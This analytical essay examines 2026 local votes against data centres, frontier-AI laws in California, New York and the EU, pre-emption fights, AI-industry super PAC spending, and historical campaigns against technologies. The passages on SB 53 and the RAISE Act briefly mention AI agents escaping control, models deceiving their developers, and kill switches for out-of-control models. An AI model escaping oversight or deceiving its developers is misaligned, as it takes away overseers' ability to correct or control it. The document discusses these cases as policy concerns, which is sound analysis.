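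Nieboer found that median support for the November limits was about 77% both in counties that Donald Trump won and in those that Kamala Harris won. More than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if that estimate is too high, the industry evidently did not gain much from its spending. Neighbours of a proposed site are the kind of small group that Olson expected to organise, and they also have the advantage of already knowing each other.

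### Electricity bills, water and AI itself

People in Ohio told WVXU that they feared higher electricity bills, noise, pollution, heavy water use and secrecy by officials. Studies cited by Fortune (2026) give some support to the worry about bills, projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade. A Cornell University study found that the extra costs in 2025 fell hardest on poorer rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

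Concern about AI itself is harder to isolate. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two. The CBS exit poll found that most voters think AI does more harm than good and that these voters tend to oppose a local data centre, while people who expect AI to help society are more open to one. People may oppose a data centre because they dislike AI, or they may come to dislike AI because their electricity bills are rising.

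The measures seem to respond to local grievances. Ohio's towns limited data centres' power, land, water and noise. Trenton's rules would allow a 20-megawatt data centre full of AI chips but not a 30-megawatt one that stores family photographs.

Companies can answer local complaints about data centres without slowing AI down. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need. If OpenAI and its rivals keep such promises, many opponents may be satisfied, but people who fear losing control of AI will have gained nothing.

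### What supporters say towns will lose

Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, has the best evidence for both sides. Its legislature's research staff estimated that the industry contributes 74,000 jobs, $5.5 billion in labour income and $9.1 billion of output a year. They also warned that unconstrained demand for power would double within ten years, mostly because of data centres, and would probably raise costs for everyone. Virginia's sales tax exemption for the industry costs about $1.9 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). That is roughly a third of the labour income, or about $26,000 for each job, so the benefit depends heavily on how many of the data centres would have come without the exemption.

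Small towns may have more to gain. The mayor of Port Washington worries about the roads and the high school without new development, and the city manager of Coweta, Oklahoma, expects local schools to benefit most from a planned project. Supporters also argue that a big customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. The utility Entergy claims that Meta's payments for one Louisiana campus will save its other customers $20 billion over 20 years.

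That saving depends on the data centre paying its full share and staying for decades. Perry's bond requirement partly addresses this by making the developer, not the village, bear the risk of a broken promise.

### How much computing power the votes stopped

Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centre and energy projects, estimates in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that the November local votes directly affected at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts of capacity, counting only projects of known size. Meta's planned 1.4-gigawatt campus at Piqua probably accounts for most of that. The affected capacity was equivalent to about 3% of the 56.7 gigawatts then under construction nationwide. Other firms put the amount under construction at 70 or 86 gigawatts, which would make the share smaller.

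An audit by SemiAnalysis that October had reached a similar result for the temporary halts. It found that local moratoriums and New York's pause covered about 21 gigawatts of projects but would probably delay only three, totalling 2.3 gigawatts. The firm expected 38 gigawatts to come online in 2027 (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026)). The audit left out the Texas permit freeze.

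*Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026), by the consultancy Rystad Energy, considers a harsher case, in which state pauses last a year longer than promised. Installed capacity at the end of 2029 would then be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. Rystad expects developers to add about 30 gigawatts a year in this period, so the shortfall equals roughly three months of building. Rystad also found that slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028, far more than the pauses do.

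Meanwhile, developers started work on 38 gigawatts of data centre capacity in the year to the autumn of 2026, twice as much as the year before, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time in More* (2026). New starts fell by 28% in the third quarter but recovered in October, so the dip may have had little to do with opposition.

Frontier models would probably be among the last things affected by a chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, which suggests that a company short of chips could cut other work first.

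### What a 25-megawatt cap rules out

The National Law Review explains that limits of 20 to 25 megawatts roughly match what people think of as a normal data centre, and that critics see no clear technical basis for them. These limits exclude the largest AI sites. Anthropic's New Carlisle site, at about 1.1 gigawatts, is 44 times the 25-megawatt limit, and a 720-megawatt building that Nscale started for Anthropic in West Virginia in October is almost 29 times the limit.

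The cap still allows some kinds of frontier work. If each AI chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, a 25-megawatt site could power about 17,000 chips. Barnett estimated that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the site would fall in the lower part of that range. It could also easily run finished models for customers. A developer might also spread a large training run over several sites, though this would be less efficient.

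### Projects that are already approved

A typical moratorium only stops officials from accepting new applications. Most American states protect vested rights, which let a developer with a valid permit finish the project under the old rules. In many states, the developer must also have spent substantial money relying on the permit. Michigan's 45 moratoriums affected almost no planned capacity, according to SemiAnalysis. Google went ahead with a campus there on land already zoned for data processing. Similarly, most German reactors already under way survived the licensing halt of 1977 to 1982.

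The effect of a moratorium therefore depends largely on its timing. One Pennsylvania township adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint had applied for a special permit, and so delayed local approval until the following year. In Aurora, Colorado, Vantage Data Centers dropped a 500-megawatt project on 23 November after months of protest, and the council voted for a moratorium that evening. Microsoft had applied to build another data centre nearby a few hours before the moratorium took effect, according to OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* (2026).

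The law also protects developers when a delay would cost them most, since opponents can usually delay a project only before construction. Nieboer estimates that a year's delay at that stage costs less than $1 million per megawatt, compared with $8.4 million to $14.7 million if the site sits idle after the chips have arrived. For a 500-megawatt project, that is less than $500 million before construction and $4.2 billion to $7.4 billion after the chips arrive.

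### Looking for another town

ABI Research's *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that more than 500 counties and municipalities restricted or banned data centres in 2026. The United States has about 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so nearly all remained open to them. Many of these lack the land or power lines for a data centre, but a developer needs only one that will agree. Nieboer expects developers to respond by pursuing more sites at once, which would lengthen the list of proposed projects even as each became less likely to be built.

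Companies can also build further away. Candidates who backed moratoriums lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama. In the week of the election, Google announced a planned $15 billion investment in Malaysia, although Cleanview considers the timing a coincidence. ABI Research, a market research firm, expects large training sites to move to federal land and remote places with their own power plants, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. Each move causes delays, and moving abroad may also expose a company to export controls on chips. So town votes may affect where frontier AI gets built more than how much gets built.

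ABI Research still predicts a sharp slowdown in new American construction from 2027, because 276 gigawatts remain in planning. Its forecast depends mostly on what the states do. By Cleanview's count, nine states with 41% of planned American capacity have governors or governors-elect who have imposed or promised a pause. All of OpenAI's planned data centres are in states whose newly elected governors support a pause. SemiAnalysis says it would worry about a strict state-wide moratorium, in Texas for example, that also stopped projects with their own power supply.

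Most of the new governors have promised to pause construction until new rules are ready. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections, but Republicans still control the state senate. New Mexico's governor-elect, Deb Haaland, plans to order a pause on her first day in office. According to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026), the state representative Micaela Lara Cadena was told in July that a moratorium was "dead on arrival". She now worries that colleagues who helped bring OpenAI and Oracle's Project Jupiter to the state will support a pause to weaken the rules that follow it.

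Rystad Energy expects the most lasting change to be in the price of a grid connection. From January, Virginia will require large customers to commit for 14 years and put up as much as $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral, or $750 million for a 500-megawatt site. States with more than half of planned capacity already have similar rules. Google or Microsoft can easily afford these terms, which are hardest on speculative developers who have no customer yet.

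## Elections and laws on frontier AI

A town can refuse a data centre, but it has no say over a model trained elsewhere. California bars its cities and counties from writing their own rules on the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Congress has passed no law on those risks, so the binding rules have come from a few American states and the European Union.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

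In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million to train. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, required developers, before training a model, to have a way of shutting it down completely. They also had to write a safety protocol and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

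The strongest clause would have barred developers from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without official approval in advance, and the attorney general could have asked a court to step in. If a violation did harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, and 30% for later violations.

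OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a threshold based on model size could give the public false confidence, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He added that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Senator Wiener replied that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers, according to his office.

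### Disclosure in California and New York

Wiener then introduced a weaker bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations that Newsom had criticised, but it does not ban the release of any model. The ban in the vetoed bill therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than the threshold, although Newsom had also received a report from his own expert group in the meantime.

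According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 is strictest for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing over $1 billion of damage in one incident. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Earlier drafts set the maximum at $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

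SB 53 has some force because a company breaks the law if it violates its own framework. If the framework promises not to release a model above some level of danger, the company must keep that promise while it remains in the framework. But the company can rewrite the framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small, equal to about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue over its latest twelve months.

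SB 53's definitions are narrow too. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 might not have qualified. The law also protects staff who assess these risks when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. That list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so this protection would probably not have covered Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after his dealings with METR.

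New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the clause that California had dropped. The clause prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as the National Law Review explained at the time. That November, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited the clause in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) as a reason not to copy SB 53 nationally. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislative leaders had agreed to amendments that removed the clause. The amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

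The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, follows SB 53 closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment made the act stricter in one respect. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the act no longer requires the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the state does not judge the model before accepting the filing. A later legislature could give the state the power to block models by adding a safety test. The state has opened its registration portal, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National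 Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require independent audits from January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

### The European Union's power to withdraw a model

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. After ChatGPT appeared, the elected European Parliament pressed for binding rules on such models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead, partly to protect their own start-ups, but the final law kept binding rules for the largest models.

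Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, the maximum would be about $1 billion.

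| Law | Models covered | Largest penalty | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 30% of training compute cost | Yes, through a court |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Over 10²⁶ operations | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Over 10²⁶ operations | $3 million per repeat violation | Not on safety grounds |
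| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest rules | 3% of worldwide turnover | Yes, within the EU |

The Commission's power has limits too. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers can dispute how far that exemption extends. A company can also keep a model out of Europe, as food companies kept GM ingredients out of European shops while selling them in America. It would lose European customers but could continue training models in Indiana.

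### The fight over pre-emption

Much of the American AI industry wants Congress to pre-empt these state laws, meaning to override them with one national rule. In May 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was instrumental in the defeat, according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because the moratorium's chief sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. A second attempt to attach pre-emption to an unrelated bill also failed, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* reports.

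President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. The order did not cancel any law. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can do that, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

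Pressure from Washington still had some effect. Colorado faced lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department over its 2024 law on AI used in important decisions, and replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026 before any court had ruled. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a law much like SB 53. The White House told the state senate's leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died there. Fiefia then unseated a Republican state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many things affect a state primary, but opposing the White House over AI did not prevent him from winning.

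In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The same plan left local authorities free to decide where data centres go, so it would have removed states' power over the models themselves but kept the local powers that opponents have used most.

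Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, then sought a compromise. Their June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have faced independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). At METR's estimated rate, time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold.

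Their formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. It would bar states from adding to developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. This makes the bill much less attractive to companies, which would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. The industry lobbyist Matt Schruers argues that conflicting state rules weigh most on small businesses. That is a fair point about AI rules in general but a weak one about these laws, because their heaviest duties begin at $500 million of revenue. His trade group also estimates, based on its own assumptions, that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

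In early December 2026 no federal statute overrode state laws on frontier AI.

### What the super PACs bought

AI money entered the 2026 elections mainly through two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light national rules. Public First wants stricter rules and opposes overriding state laws. Its nonprofit arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News (2026). HR NEWS (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the money on condition that none be spent on elections.

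Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit (2026) published the count. Public First spent over $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won. Leading the Future had a higher win rate, but it had backed many candidates who were almost certain to win. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis by The Intercept.

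Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40 of the 48 candidates had a 95% chance of winning anyway and the other eight had an even chance. Leading the Future would then expect about 42 winners even if its advertisements persuaded nobody. It actually had 41, which is consistent with its money having no effect on results but doesn't prove that. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that an allied super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a normally safe state that turned competitive.

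The industry's best-known success came in June, in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state assembly, lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39.1% with most votes counted. Leading the Future's network spent about $8 million against Bores, but Public First's network spent more supporting him, $13.2 million according to HR NEWS or $15 million according to NDTV Profit. Lasher also had the governor's endorsement and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg. The gap was only about four points, so the attacks might have decided the result, but they may also have helped Bores by making him known as the candidate the AI industry feared.

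The victory drew such strong objections from OpenAI's staff that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Wiener won a seat in the House in November with Public First's help, and so did Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

Donors also did not always get the support they had paid for. Leading the Future spent over $2 million backing Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose. But a lobby needs fewer allies to block a law than to pass one. Access to a handful of committee chairs or senators may be enough, and donors can buy that access by spending in safe seats, without changing any election result.

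### What voters cared about

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres important to their vote for Congress, with 23% saying "crucial" and 33% saying "major", according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. An October poll by *The New York Times* and Siena found that fewer than 1% considered them the most important issue. Gallup's respondents ranked them tenth of eleven issues, ahead of climate change. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, cites both the Siena and Gallup polls.

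Both findings can be true, because a voter who cares most about prices may also call AI a major factor, along with corruption and health care. The exit poll measures how many people considered AI at all, and the October poll measures how many put it first. The October figure suggests that few people will change sides over AI alone, while the exit poll suggests that a politician's opponent can add it to a list of complaints. Neither poll is good evidence of support for laws on frontier models, since a voter worried only about electricity bills would count in the 56%.

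Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats somewhat in the 2026 midterms, when they won at least 259 House seats to 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, people who opposed a local data centre preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25%, according to the researchers' account in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). The link remained after they controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have adopted the party's view of data centres, so the survey doesn't show which came first. The economy seems to have been a much larger cause of the victory.

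Politicians may still read it that way, and legislation depends on how they behave. Governor Greg Abbott feared the vote and moved against data centre permits in Texas before it took place.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January, Democrats can stop any pre-emption bill they dislike. Their committee chairs can also summon executives and subpoena internal documents, which could reduce the companies' information advantage. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), several chairs have promised investigations, and companies' disclosure of safety incidents is on the agenda.

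Passing a law is harder. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats need at least four Republicans. If President Trump vetoes a bill, an override needs two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would then need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A bill that strictly regulates the companies is very unlikely to attract that many.

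Democrats might do better by adding narrower measures to bills the president wants to sign, although two attempts to pass pre-emption this way failed. Limits on selling advanced chips to China have the best prospects, because the leaders of both parties in the House support putting them in the annual defence bill. These limits would constrain Chinese developers more than American ones. The parties also show signs of agreement on safety. A new House caucus on AI safety has a Republican among its three chairs, and Trahan's rewritten bill would require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, though Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December.

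The states may act first. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, up from 24, and have won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas and Ohio. Attorneys general enforce laws like SB 53 and can sue under ordinary consumer law even in states with no AI law.

### Proposals that could stop a release

A few US proposals go beyond disclosure. A 2025 Senate bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would ban developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes this as enough to hurt the largest companies, but $1 million is only about 1% of Anthropic's average daily revenue over the past year. If a court enforced the ban, it would matter more than the fine.

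Trump officials considered requiring government clearance for some frontier models in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking. One official compared the idea to the approval of new medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. That summer the government used export controls to interrupt Anthropic's sales of two models. It did not need a new vote in Congress to do this, and the president can also lift such controls.

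Hochul said in September that New York might add "kill switches" to the RAISE Act for isolating or shutting down out-of-control models, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). SB 1047 would have required a similar capability from 2025.

South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires safety measures for the largest models but caps fines at 30 million won, around $20,000. Britain's government promised in 2024 to set requirements for the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill and wants international principles first. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. Its regulators can therefore keep a model off the market, but their tests mostly cover political content and do not apply to models that a company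 uses only internally.

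## What distinguishes the cases that worked

Unlike many opponents of earlier technologies, opponents of frontier AI in the United States and Europe have no single decision to fight over, because no official has to approve a frontier training run. The table compares 20 campaigns by the conditions they worked under. "Cheap to go without" means cheap for whoever would have had to give the technology up.

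| Case | What opponents won | Veto point within reach | Cheap to go without | Who had to agree | Warning event | Allies among experts or officials | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Delay | No | No | Many mill owners | No | No | A few years |
| Swing riots, 1830–31 | Delay | No | Yes, for many farmers | Many farmers | No | Some magistrates | About ten years |
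| US West Coast docks, 1960 | Terms, share of gains | Strikes, work rules | No | Employers' association | No | No | Decades, with new contracts |
| London printers, 1978–87 | Delay | Strikes, until 1986 | No | One company | No | No | About seven years |
| US East Coast docks, 2024 | Terms | Strikes | Yes, ordinary cranes | Employers' association | No | President Biden | Contract runs to 2030 |
| Hollywood, 2023 | Terms | Strikes | Yes, human writers and actors | Studios, jointly | No | No | Renewed in 2026 |
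| Atmospheric nuclear tests, 1963 | Redirection underground | No | Yes, underground tests | Three governments | Fallout | Scientists | 63 years |
| Nuclear Freeze, 1980s | Softer language, earlier talks | No | No | Two governments | Only Hiroshima | Members of Congress | Later treaties lapsed by 2026 |
| Swedish bomb, to 1968 | Delay, then a stop | Partly, the ruling party | Partly, given US protection | One government | Only Hiroshima | Foreign minister | 58 years |
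| Semipalatinsk, 1989–91 | Stop | Threat of a coal strike | Partly, an Arctic site | One government | Gas leak | Kazakhstan's leader | 37 years |
| German reactors | Delay, then a stop | Courts, licences, elections | No | One government | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Social Democrats, Greens | Since 2023 |
| Austrian reactor, 1978 | Stop | Referendum | Yes, hydropower, imports | One electorate | No | Opposition leaders | 48 years |
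| French reactors | One plant cancelled | No | No | One government | Chernobyl | Few | Since 1981, at that site |
| US reactors | Delays, some stops | Hearings, courts, counties | Yes, once demand slowed | Each utility | Three Mile Island | Some states | Decades, now easing |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, 1977 | Terms | City council | Yes, a short wait | One city | No | Some biologists | 49 years, with revisions |
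| GM crops in Europe | Delay, then terms | EU council votes | Yes, ordinary crops | Five governments | Only unrelated scares | Green ministers | 28 years, looser from 2028 |
| CFCs | Stop | Partly, boycott and lawsuit | Yes, substitutes | Nearly all governments | Ozone hole | Atmospheric scientists | 39 years |
| Geoengineering tests | Two tests stopped | Funder, launch company | Yes | One funder or company | No | Review panel | Since 2011, weakening |
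| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | One company withdrew | Staff refusal | Yes, one contract | One company | No | No | Seven years |
| Town votes on data centres, 2026 | Local bans and limits | Ballots, zoning | Yes, for most towns | One town each | No | Some governors | Months so far |

Several entries are matters of judgement, and a veto point is easier to recognise after somebody has used it. Still, opponents who stopped more than a single project had at least partial access to a veto point. Opponents without one won a delay, as the Swing rioters did, or a change that required governments to give up little, as in 1963. The five cases without allies among experts or officials were all disputes between workers and employers. Workers can withhold their labour, but other opponents usually need someone in office to act for them.

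Most of the longest-lasting gains cost little to maintain, and in most cases a single government, company or bargaining body could grant what the opponents wanted. The CFC phase-out is the only case in which nearly all governments gave up a profitable product, and by then the leading producer expected to sell the replacement.

Only six of the 20 cases had a fresh warning event, and Chernobyl changed little in France. Koopmans and Duyvendak (1995), in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, counted protests reported by one national newspaper in each of four countries before and after the accident. Protest surged only in Germany, although radiation in some parts of France reached 400 times the normal level. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 Germans had demonstrated against a planned nuclear reprocessing plant in Bavaria, so they had an organisation and a target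 ready. The Dutch government, which faced an election, quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to each rally there. An accident can therefore change policy without a protest movement if politicians fear voters.

Comparing one technology under two sets of conditions gives better evidence than counting cases. The same companies sold GM crops in Europe and America, and London's printers faced much the same machines in 1978 and 1986. Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar contrast with the lie detector, which was equally unreliable in courts and workplaces. American judges kept its results out of a 1922 trial and then required scientific evidence to rest on generally accepted methods. Employers faced no such check, and by 1983 they were giving more than a million tests a year. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using lie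 detectors.

### Harrison's estimates

Harrison's other 2023 study of protest compared several technologies with AI. It considered what drove each technology's development, including who was building it and what it was worth to companies and governments, and why people wanted to restrain it. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, then judged how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome.

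Harrison gave the highest range, 40 to 70 points, to Britain's tighter emissions targets of 2019, which followed the Extinction Rebellion climate protests. Europe's GM moratorium got 30 to 50 points, Reagan's turn towards arms control 20 to 40, and Germany's nuclear phase-out 10 to 30. Kazakhstan's decision to give up its nuclear weapons and the treaties that followed Reagan's turn each got 5 to 15, and Sweden's decision got 1 to 15.

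The share of successes due to protest depends on how likely success was without it, as well as on how many percentage points protest added. If protest caused no backlash, a rise from 10% to 40% would mean it accounted for three in four successes, while a rise from 60% to 90% would mean it accounted for only one in three.

Harrison first defined the figure as 100% minus the chance of the outcome without protest. Jobst Heitzig, a reader, pointed out that this treats the outcome as certain once people protest. For example, if the GM moratorium had a 60% chance without protest and an 80% chance with it, the first definition would give a figure of 40 points, though protest had added only 20. Harrison accepted the point and redefined the figure as the difference between the two chances, but did not say whether the numbers had changed.

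Another reader, Mikhail Samin, doubted that the cases apply to AI. Samin wrote that none of the protesters had faced companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that governments considered uniquely important to national competitiveness. Harrison answered that biotech and energy companies had lobbied hard too, and that some Swedish politicians had thought nuclear weapons vital to their country's security.

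The AI industry's spending is still far below Samin's figure. Its main network of super PACs spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, but the companies could now afford much more. In 2023 Harrison was reassured that OpenAI was valued at only about $30 billion and Anthropic at about $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026 was as large as those two valuations combined.

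### Resisted temptations and untaken paths

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for "resisted technological temptations". Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines these as cases in which concern about harms that would not soon fall on the decision-maker outweighed the incentive to go ahead. AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Regulators approved several Covid vaccines before anyone ran a Covid challenge trial.

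Protesters had little to do with that delay. Ethics boards must approve medical research, and AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains that regulators are blamed for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something useful. A licensing body for AI might be cautious for the same reason.

The value of what people gave up by resisting a technology is very uncertain. AI Impacts gives two estimates of how many lives faster Covid trials could have saved, one of many thousands and the other of 100,000 to a million. It also doubts that decision-makers were as tempted as these totals suggest, because a vaccine maker could not have collected most of the benefit of ending the pandemic sooner. AI companies can charge for most of what their models do, so their temptation is probably stronger.

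Maas collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint and rated each, by his own judgement, for how strong the restraint was and how well it might transfer to artificial general intelligence. He cautioned that many needed much more analysis. In a Verfassungsblog essay, he estimates that governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. He also describes projects that governments dropped without much public campaigning, such as a Soviet forerunner of the internet. The collection is therefore better evidence that states can hold back than that citizens can make them.

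### Known successes, rival causes and later reversals

Researchers who look for precedents tend to start from successes, but a feature common among successes may be just as common among failures. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 100 campaigns succeeded, and that 16 of those 20 had a veto point, as did 64 of the 80 that failed. The success rate is then 20% with or without a veto point. Failed campaigns are easy to find. Kolb's *Protest and Opportunities*, for example, mentions the protests against the invasion of Iraq. But most of the cases in the table won something, so its patterns are only suggestive.

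Kolb studied nuclear power in 18 countries because earlier researchers had mostly compared four or fewer and kept returning to France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. His result on open political systems depended on which countries he included, and he still had to leave out eight because they lacked good studies in English. A reader of Harrison's work described a different bias. When protesters defeat a technology quickly, people later assume that it was doomed anyway, and it drops out of the record.

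Rival causes are a harder problem than missing cases. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to buyers who thought petrol cars were more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. The Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies social change, reviewed four historical cases and found that historians disagreed about which causes were present, let alone how much each had mattered. Giugni and Bosi, in *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment*, say the main challenge in their field is linking a movement's activities to later changes.

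Whether a campaign seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. Harrison wrote in 2023 that universities had in effect stopped outdoor geoengineering experiments, and dismissed the start-up Make Sunsets partly because it had raised only $750,000. Two years later, Stardust raised $60 million. Google's promise about weapons looked like a lasting victory until the company dropped it in 2025.

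### Where frontier AI stands in 2026

Opponents of frontier AI have many ways to block data centres but few ways to block models. Even the European Commission can restrict models only in the European market, just as Europe's GM moratorium applied only there.

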